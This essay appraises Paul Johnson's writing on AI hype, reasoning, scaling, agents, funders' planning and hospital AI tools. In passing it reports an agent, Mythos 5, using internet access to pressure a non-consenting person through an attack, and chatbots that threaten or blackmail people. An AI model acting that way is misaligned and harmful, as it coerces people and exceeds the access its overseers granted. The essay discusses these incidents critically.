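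Other researchers dispute what should count as emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple, similar parts produce something new, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which the system's structure or inputs are already complex. A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing looks like "knowledge-in" emergence, which is fairly close to Johnson's sausage analogy.

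But none of this makes powerful AI safe. A hacking ability that improves a little with every release can become as dangerous as one that appears overnight. Miller quotes Schaeffer, who says that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The extra warning wouldn't be enough to give people control over it.

In *The Inevitability Machine*, Johnson also argues that capability isn't authority. He might be sharper than a sitting president, he writes, but the president has the nuclear codes. A capable model therefore gains no power over people unless they grant it to the model or to the company that owns it. This is a useful reminder that people decide which systems to connect a model to. But a model can also use hacking or deception to get access that nobody granted. AISI let its agents use the internet, and Mythos 5 used that access to pressure a person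 who hadn't agreed to any of this.

Johnson has firmer support for the claim that writing on existential risk often rests on weak assumptions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, found through a database search in September 2024. They found many bold claims with little evidence. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control over AI to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, which Johnson says such stories leave out.

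The review excludes the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the debate takes place, and its search predates the recent evidence about agents. Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove these imagined futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their findings are a good reason to distrust predictions about machines becoming conscious and seizing power. But the AISI incident didn't require a conscious machine, and a paper's weak argument for a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

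### How AI works and what it can't do

Johnson regards pessimism about AI as the industry's story of inevitability "with the sign flipped". Both stories hide the choices people are making. In *The Inevitability Machine* he draws on the sociologists Jens Beckert and Richard Bronk, who argue that people facing deep uncertainty rely on stories about the future, and that these stories help bring the future about. Johnson adds that the founders and funders who tell the most influential stories about AI also profit from them. He then goes through the industry's favourite words, including "reasoning", "autonomy" and "scaling laws", and asks what each conceals.

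Johnson makes some claims about how AI works and others about what it will never be able to do. Test results can refute the second kind, but they can't settle whether a system that gets the right answer understands it.

When OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, Johnson (2024) wrote in *No, OpenAI's new model is not 'reasoning.'* that language models are "prediction machines", not "reasoning machines". By 2026 he accepted that models like o1 write out intermediate steps, and that these improve their answers on some tasks. But he says companies have only automated the prompting users once did by hand. He leaves out a stage of training in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, so that it learns which steps tend to work.

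The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a reply to another writer, criticises attempts to dismiss AI as a program that guesses words, and denies that this describes how the models work. Even if Johnson's description is right, it need not limit what a model can do, because predicting the next line of a correct proof may require much of what people call reasoning. His practical worry holds either way, because people who believe that a machine reasons may stop checking its answers.

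In January 2026 Johnson gave a similar explanation of chatbots that threaten or blackmail people. Citing a new paper, he wrote that these are extreme versions of ordinary human behaviour, such as bargaining and ultimatums, which the models reproduce from their training text. He thinks readers who send him such cases as proof of sentience are mistaken, since it is "probabilities all the way down". That is a sound reply about sentience, but a model with access to someone's email can do damage with a blackmail message whether or not it is conscious.

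Johnson's claims about permanent limits are easier to test. He discussed "the intelligence of a hunch" in an early 2026 issue subtitled "What AI Will Never Have". In *The Inevitability Machine*, he explains that models perform induction, which means finding patterns in past data and projecting them forward. He says machines can't perform abduction and won't develop the ability. Abduction means guessing at an explanation from little evidence, as a nurse does when she senses that something is wrong before the patient's chart shows it. He also says language models "can't handle what they haven't seen."

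Recent results in mathematics are evidence against his view. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Some of the hunches behind that proof may have been Alpöge's own. But OpenAI's models found a proof that no one had written before, and finding one usually takes guesses about which approach might work.

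Johnson might credit such results to "neuro-symbolic" systems, which add explicit rules to pattern recognition and which he thinks do reason. He cites a paper from Tufts University in which one of these systems solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best model of a kind used to control robots. OpenAI did put its proof into a rule-based system, the proof-checking language Lean, but it did so the day after its models had found the proof, so Lean confirmed the ideas and didn't supply them.

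The nurse's hunch is harder to judge. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a nurse may be reacting to a change in a patient's face that nobody has recorded. Johnson is right if he means only that AI can't use information it doesn't receive. But that limit would shrink as hospitals recorded more, so it wouldn't justify the word "never".

### Scaling and meaning

In March 2026 Johnson wrote that "the scaling law was never actually a law." Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train it. A common formula is L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the error, C the computing power, and L₀ the error that no amount of computing would remove. Researchers choose a and b to fit past results. If b were 0.05, halving the removable part of the error would take about a million times as much computing.

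Johnson is right that the formula is a curve fitted to data and that the trend continues only while companies pay for it. "Gravity doesn't need your continued investment," he writes. The formula predicts error on text, not when a model will become generally intelligent. But a pattern can be a useful guide without being a law of physics. Johnson says we should ask who benefits from calling it a law rather than whether it will hold, but a government deciding how soon to regulate needs to ask both.

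He also warns that high-quality human writing may run out within a few years, so models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier models. Progress hadn't stalled by May 2026. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) describes continued gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in reporting progress, but the gains are real. They don't prove the scaling law, because companies also improved their training methods.

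Johnson made his remark about scaling while introducing an interview with Beth Rudden, the founder of Bast AI and a former chief data officer at IBM. Rudden argues that data taken out of context has patterns but no meaning. A caregiver might ask why her husband is "acting weird" after an accident, while his clinical record reads "behavioral dysregulation". Rudden thinks understanding lies in the gap between the two descriptions. She wants to record how patients and caregivers try to make sense of medical language and use this to build an "ontology", a formal map of a field's concepts and how they relate. Johnson notes that managers and frontline staff may have different maps, so choosing one is a political decision.

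The example doesn't show that language models need such a map. Their training text includes both clinical writing and ordinary questions about illness, so they can learn to connect the two phrases. A map that experts have checked could still make errors easier to find. Rudden's other proposal, which doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, is that people should be able to consent to the use of their data and be paid for it. She calls data a "belonging", a word she took from a museum curator who used it for Indigenous collections.

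### Agents that act without setting their own goals

In April 2025, Johnson wrote in *Deep Dives*, his series of longer essays, that there was no such thing as a "fully autonomous" agent. He later cited Cruise's "driverless" taxis, which called on remote human operators every few miles. He also argued that agents can't revise their own goals or rethink the purpose of their work. As in his essay on hallucination, he would divide responsibility among developers, users and the system.

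Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* treats full autonomy as something developers could build and recommends that they don't. It warns that agents able to write and run their own code beyond the developer's limits could override human control. This standard for autonomy is lower than Johnson's, since an agent might meet it while pursuing exactly the goal someone gave it.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) helps explain the danger. People give an AI system a goal and constraints, and the system finds the means. A driverless car needs this freedom because it can't consult anyone in the split second before a crash, but the freedom also reduces human control. Mythos 5 chose an attack as a means, so Johnson's point about goals would not have protected anyone from it. His concern about responsibility is better founded. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also warns that accountability becomes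 harder to trace as agents become more autonomous.

Johnson interviewed Evan Ratliff about how agents perform in practice. Ratliff is a journalist who set up a real company staffed by AI agents for his podcast *Shell Game*. Johnson introduces the interview in *What Happens When Your Coworkers Are AI Agents* (January 2026) by listing problems such as an agent that makes something up, stores it in memory and later repeats it as fact. He adds that language models "don't really do anything on their own". Ratliff's interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking raises the related problem that agents need triggers to start and conditions for stopping.

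Johnson called the gap between hype and reality "massive", which was fair at the time. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Agents still fail on more than half of these projects, and the index doesn't test whether they can run a company together, as Ratliff's were supposed to do.

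## How Johnson thinks systems change, and how organisations should decide about AI

Johnson wants people to stop planning as though they could foresee the effects of what they do. He and Michelle Shevin, a former senior program manager at the Ford Foundation, set out an alternative in two essays for Tech Policy Press. The essays address the foundations that fund work on technology policy, because funders' decisions limit what other organisations can try.

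### Against the if-then plan

A foundation usually asks an applicant for a theory of change, a plan stating which actions should cause which results. The applicant names a problem, a deadline and a budget, and the foundation later asks what the money achieved. In *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, Shevin and Johnson (2026) trace this habit to funders' assumptions that studying a system's parts separately explains the whole, that the parts work like a machine's, and that only measurable things count as knowledge.

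The essay draws on Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in the 1970s that this kind of problem-solving doesn't suit social problems. They called these problems "wicked" because people disagree about what the problem is and nobody can be certain when it is solved. But they also thought planners had little chance to learn by trial and error, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it. Johnson recommends learning from experiments, so his advice suits only changes small enough to undo.

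His other main source is Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who ranked the places where people can intervene in a system. She put "the power to transcend paradigm" at the top. This is the ability to step outside the assumptions on which a system runs. Shevin and Johnson think funders need to step outside the assumption of if-then thinking. They would keep goals and theories of change, which help a group see how its work relates to other people's, but treat the goals as provisional. For example, a charity that has promised to train 500 officials to use a chatbot should be free to change its plan if the officials' agency bans the chatbot halfway through.

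Most of the effort would go into "relational infrastructure", the lasting relationships through which people in a system notice changes, learn and act together. The essay concludes that these relationships "are the intervention". At present a foundation deals with each grantee separately, and grantees write reports that few people read. If the grantees talked to one another instead, each would learn things that changed its plans, and some would find reasons to act together.

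People who work together may still describe a problem differently. In a meeting about AI, one person may mean a text generator by "AI" and another a machine that reasons. Johnson and Shevin (2025), in *How Philanthropy Can Use the "AI Moment" to Build More Just Futures*, prefer "translational infrastructure", a continuing conversation among peers, to the usual remedy of a training session or two from an expert. It has worked when people understand one another well enough to coordinate, even if they still disagree.

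Instead of fixed targets, Shevin and Johnson would have funders watch for five signs of change:

- New ways of describing the problem catch on.
- New alliances form, or people whom others had excluded join in.
- Small practices spread without anyone pushing them.
- People adopt new technical defaults, categories or protocols.
- Information flows differently, in ways that shift imbalances of power.

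### When nobody knows the odds

In September 2024, Johnson published an essay on risk and uncertainty, complaining in the subtitle that "we" don't know the difference "and it shows". Law & Liberty's *What if the world we live in truly is as unpredictable* explains the distinction using the work of the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. People face risk when they know the odds but not the outcome, as with a coin toss. They face uncertainty when they don't know the odds either and may not have imagined some of the outcomes.

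The difference matters to a funder comparing grants, who needs the odds to work out how many people each grant is likely to help. A grant with a one-in-five chance of keeping 1,000 families housed will keep 200 housed on average, and the funder can compare that with a grant sure to help 150.

Some theorists reply that people should assign probabilities anyway, because anyone without a consistent set of them is open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain and the chance of no rain both at 60 per cent. She would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* gives Kay and King's answer that rational people don't bet on most things and usually say "I don't know".

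Every grant a foundation makes is a bet that the money will do more good there than elsewhere. *Risk and uncertainty* offers foundations a more useful view, that the grounds for estimating a probability lie on a continuum from very good to almost none. A funder with poor evidence can still make a rough guess, start with a small grant and revise the guess. The funder can then share Johnson's humility about forecasts and still compare grants.

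In Untangled's *Some Links* (2025), Johnson complains that writers on complexity lack a theory of technology. He thinks the economist Brian Arthur came closest, by explaining how technologies and economies evolve together, but Arthur wrote about markets rather than people and power. Developing Economics' *Systems Thinking, Polycrisis, and the Blind Spot of Power* (2025) similarly criticises prominent systems thinkers for blaming "humanity" for crises that have identifiable beneficiaries and victims. Both complaints are too sweeping, because the Tavistock researchers at the coal mine analysed machines and workers as one system, and a school called critical systems thinking has studied power and exclusion since the 1980s.

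The same issue introduces Johnson's interview with Aarn Wennekers, whom he invited after reading *Systems Thinking Isn’t Enough Anymore* (prairieoyster24, 2025). The essay advises company boards to learn to recognise tipping points, build experiments into their strategy and aim for resilience rather than perfect foresight. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) expresses more doubt that anyone can design a complex system from scratch. Its example is the first electric grid, which began in 1881 as a handful of lamps connected to a water wheel in Godalming, England, and which thousands of people then spent decades extending. Both essays favour starting with something small that works, and whether something works is easier to check than the quality of a relationship.

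### The Minnesota plan to predict which children were "at risk"

Johnson and Shevin's 2025 essay illustrates their method with a case from Minnesota. Public officials there had a philanthropy-funded plan to use government records to predict which children might eventually come into contact with the police. They wanted the model to give an "early warning" so the state could offer those children support to keep them out of trouble.

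The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a community organisation, examined the plan and found two ways to frame the problem. Officials thought the state didn't know which children were at risk, which led to a tool for predicting it. On the other view, heavy policing and poverty put the children at risk, which leads to changes in policing and schools instead. Policing and poverty also shaped the records from which the tool would learn, so it would rate a child whom the police often stop as dangerous even if she behaved no differently from children elsewhere.

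The Alliance had information that the officials lacked, because parents and students had described in hundreds of listening sessions how schools profiled, watched and criminalised them. The Alliance put these concerns into a policy brief about the "school-to-prison pipeline" and spent months talking with officials. Residents prepared by studying the problem together, partly through activities such as "algorithmic improv". At first the officials thought the community didn't understand the technology, but by the end, according to Johnson and Shevin, they regarded the community's expertise as critical. The officials dropped the model, and a new board called Transforming Systems Together gave the people most affected by public decisions a regular voice in them.

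This is a good example of translation, but it depends on cause and effect throughout. According to the essay, the Alliance's evidence and brief ended the plan and led to the board. The Alliance opposed the model because similar tools had made "at-risk" a label that systems planned around. In effect, it predicted that if Minnesota labelled children, the label would harm them. The case counts against the officials' if-then plan, which rested on a poor account of the causes, but not against if-then reasoning in general.

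Johnson and Shevin tell the story as advocates of the approach, and they don't say whether the officials had other reasons to drop the model, whether the board has changed any decisions or whether fewer children now end up in court. To find out, a funder could compare schools' referrals to the police before and after the board began its work, and compare them with referrals in similar counties.

### How would a funder know it had failed?

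Shevin and Johnson want funders to seek "right relationship" instead of traditional targets. They compare it to balance, which people have to keep seeking, and say it is "more readily felt than understood". That makes it very hard to observe from outside. Grantees may feel that a relationship has gone wrong while the foundation feels that it is going well. This is likely because, as the earlier essay explains, grantees who depend on a funder's money tend to hide problems from it. The funder's power therefore distorts its own feeling of right relationship more than any other signal it could rely on.

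The five signs are easier to observe, but nothing on the list would count as failure. Alliances form and phrases catch on in most fields over a few years, whether or not a foundation pays for them, and a harmful idea can catch on as easily as a useful one. Funders could define failure without going back to rigid targets. They could keep the goal provisional but write down at the start what they expect to see in two years and what would persuade them to stop, and record why each time they change it.

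### Starting from the future

Johnson and Shevin argue that funders who ask "What should we do about AI?" have already assumed that AI belongs in the answer. They recommend "mapping backward", in which people first describe the world they want, then work back to the present, and only then decide whether AI has a role.

Mapping backward still relies partly on cause-and-effect thinking, although the essay says it breaks with such thinking. Working back from a future to a present step means believing that the step will help bring that future about. Planners often write theories of change this way, beginning with the long-term goal. Mapping backward does change the choice of goal, which no longer depends on what a technology company sells.

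In May 2026, Johnson interviewed Bo Young Lee of AI4All about where such goals come from and about Silicon Valley's "imaginaries", its unstated pictures of the future. Lee starts from the bunkers and fortified compounds that some leading technologists have built. She thinks these technologists see civilisation as fragile, expect disruption, and are concerned with who will build what comes next. People who see the future this way, she argues, won't put much effort into privacy, safety or products for those they don't expect to survive.

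The bunkers are weak evidence for this. A fear of collapse could equally make a technologist more careful, and Lee would need to show that people who built bunkers made worse products than those who didn't. Her explanation of why women use AI less than men is better supported. Research shows that women face harsher consequences than men for the same mistakes at work, so a tool that often makes mistakes is riskier for them. If she is right, researchers should find a smaller gap in AI use at workplaces that treat men's and women's mistakes equally.

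Lee also describes a philanthropy that gave three organisations seven-figure grants each to build AI agents to tutor low-income college students. In her view, the funder started with the technology. AI4All asks its trainees to choose a social problem first and then consider what role AI might have. After the interview, Johnson turned the idea into a planning exercise called "Imagining Otherwise", which asks teams to imagine several futures and decide what they are willing to stop doing.

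### What an organisation should keep for people

In February 2026, when companies such as Microsoft and Shopify were requiring staff to use AI and Meta was tying performance to it, Johnson published *What Must Remain Human?*, a nine-step procedure for organisations deciding about AI. It begins with "Step 0: Are you sure?" An organisation may object to the environmental harm from data centres or to the treatment of the people who label data. Johnson says it should also refuse AI where rare errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

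If the organisation goes ahead, it lists the work that people must keep before it considers what to automate. Johnson's rule is that "If a task requires deciding why, whether, or for whom, it stays human-led." Machines can take on tasks with explicit inputs, clear criteria for success and no serious consequences in unusual cases. The organisation then assigns roles, redesigns the workflow, names who is accountable for each decision and keeps checking whether staff have stopped questioning the machine. Johnson would sometimes slow work down on purpose, for example by having someone sleep on a decision.

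Two scandals show why he wants so many safeguards. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and the state often seized tax refunds and garnished wages automatically. By Johnson's account, nobody had established who should verify the system or answer for its mistakes. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that human review doesn't help if the reviewer only approves what the machine produces. Caseworkers looked at the computer's risk scores but treated them as verdicts. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

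Johnson has since built the procedure into a framework called STEWARD. As Kolab Connect's *The Two Questions Every Leader Should Answer Before Using AI* explains, S stands for "See the System" and T for "Trace What Must Stay Human". He teaches the full framework in a four-week course. In a workshop on the first step, Johnson's *Before you buy the tool, see the system*, participants bring a use of AI they are considering and ask three questions:

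- What future do they want, and would the tool help or hinder it?
- What is the system made of, and what don't they know about it?
- Who benefits when things go well, and who bears the cost when they don't?

After answering the questions, teams decide whether to proceed, pause or decline. The questions are useful because, unlike an order to adopt AI, they make declining a normal outcome. But they don't settle how to weigh benefits to one group against harm to another, so two careful teams could give the same answers and make opposite decisions.

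The second step has a different weakness. Johnson's *Trace What Must Remain Human & What Machines Do Well* lists meaning-making, judgement under uncertainty, relational knowledge and ethical discernment as capacities that nobody can delegate. The list mixes claims about what machines can't do, which better models may overturn, with claims about what people shouldn't hand over. For example, a family accused of fraud should be able to question an official who can answer for the decision, even if a machine would have decided correctly. That reason doesn't depend on the limits of AI, so an organisation would do better to base its list on reasons like it.

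Angelica Quicksey's example of the burned-out call centre staff shows a further problem with Johnson's rule, which sorts tasks one at a time. Each easy call looks suitable for a machine, but Johnson writes that the easy calls had given the staff rhythm and rest. The harm came from the mix of work that remained, so an organisation that follows his procedure also needs to look at the whole working day it leaves people with.

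### Three hospital cases

For evidence from a workplace, Johnson spoke to Hilke Schellmann, an investigative journalist and professor at New York University, about her reporting in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, which meant that the woman's kidneys weren't working properly and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

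Johnson's *The Age of Algorithmic Deference* says that an algorithm generated the order for fluids. Schellmann's article gives a slightly different account, in which the alert created urgency and the hospital's protocol turned it into an order. Her version supports Johnson's larger argument better than his own does. The alert may have been right about sepsis. The step from a warning to a fixed treatment nearly went wrong, and a person with authority was already in charge of that step. Johnson concludes that hospitals should decide who may override an alert, and how, before they install the system.

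Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, had doubts about BioButton, a chest sensor that the hospital introduced on her cancer unit in 2023. It tracked vital signs and sent frequent alerts that she found too vague to act on. Managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe replied that heart rate and temperature change late in such a stroke, after slurred speech, which the sensor couldn't detect. She felt managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

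UC Davis stopped using the BioButton device after about a year. According to Scientific American, the hospital ran it alongside its existing monitors and dropped it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Johnson complains that hospitals drop such tools quietly, so the next hospital learns nothing. That criticism is fair, but the trial itself went rather well, because it was an if-then test with a measurable result and it protected nurses from a poor tool.

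Mount Sinai in New York develops some of its own AI. A wound-care nurse there suggested a tool to predict which patients would get bedsores, and she now trains her colleagues to use it. Johnson calls it the hospital's most successful tool. Scientific American reports that many staff have adopted it, but does not report a drop in bedsores. Schellmann warns that smaller and rural hospitals can't afford to build their own systems, so the most vulnerable patients may get the worst ones.

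Alerts can also work well. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes TREWS, a sepsis system that researchers deployed at five hospitals. Over two years, it produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases. It detected far more sepsis than other AI tools, more clinicians adopted it, and doctors ordered the first antibiotic much sooner. Good detection and clinicians' willingness to use the system both seem to have mattered.

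### Does AI's success at coding carry over to other work?

Johnson doubts that AI will transform most jobs as quickly as its makers expect. In March 2026 he published an issue called *Sorry Dario, Work Is Weirder Than That*, apparently addressed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A month earlier, he had criticised Matt Shumer, whose widely read essay "Something Big Is Happening" drew on watching AI learn to code. Johnson quoted a reply to Shumer by Helen Edwards of the Artificiality Institute, who compared his reasoning to expecting a calculator that beats people at arithmetic to beat them at parenting. She argued that software has unusual advantages for AI, such as automated tests and clear criteria for success.

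Schellmann's early 2026 article includes some evidence from outside programming. Hoping to save clinicians' time, many hospitals bought AI tools that listen to doctors' conversations with patients and write the clinical notes. According to Scientific American, studies have found that these tools save between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day. Mount Sinai uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. But a nurse at the hospital testified that nurses must still check Sofiya's work, and Schellmann doesn't say whether the 200 hours account for that time.

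These gains are modest, which fits Johnson's view that a job is more than its easily automated tasks. They may grow if better models make fewer mistakes and so need less checking.

Edwards's comparison also leaves out a large amount of work between arithmetic and parenting. Accounting software can check whether a company's books balance, but an accountant still has to judge whether the underlying figures are genuine. An organisation deciding about AI would learn more by asking how easily it can check each task than whether the whole job resembles coding.
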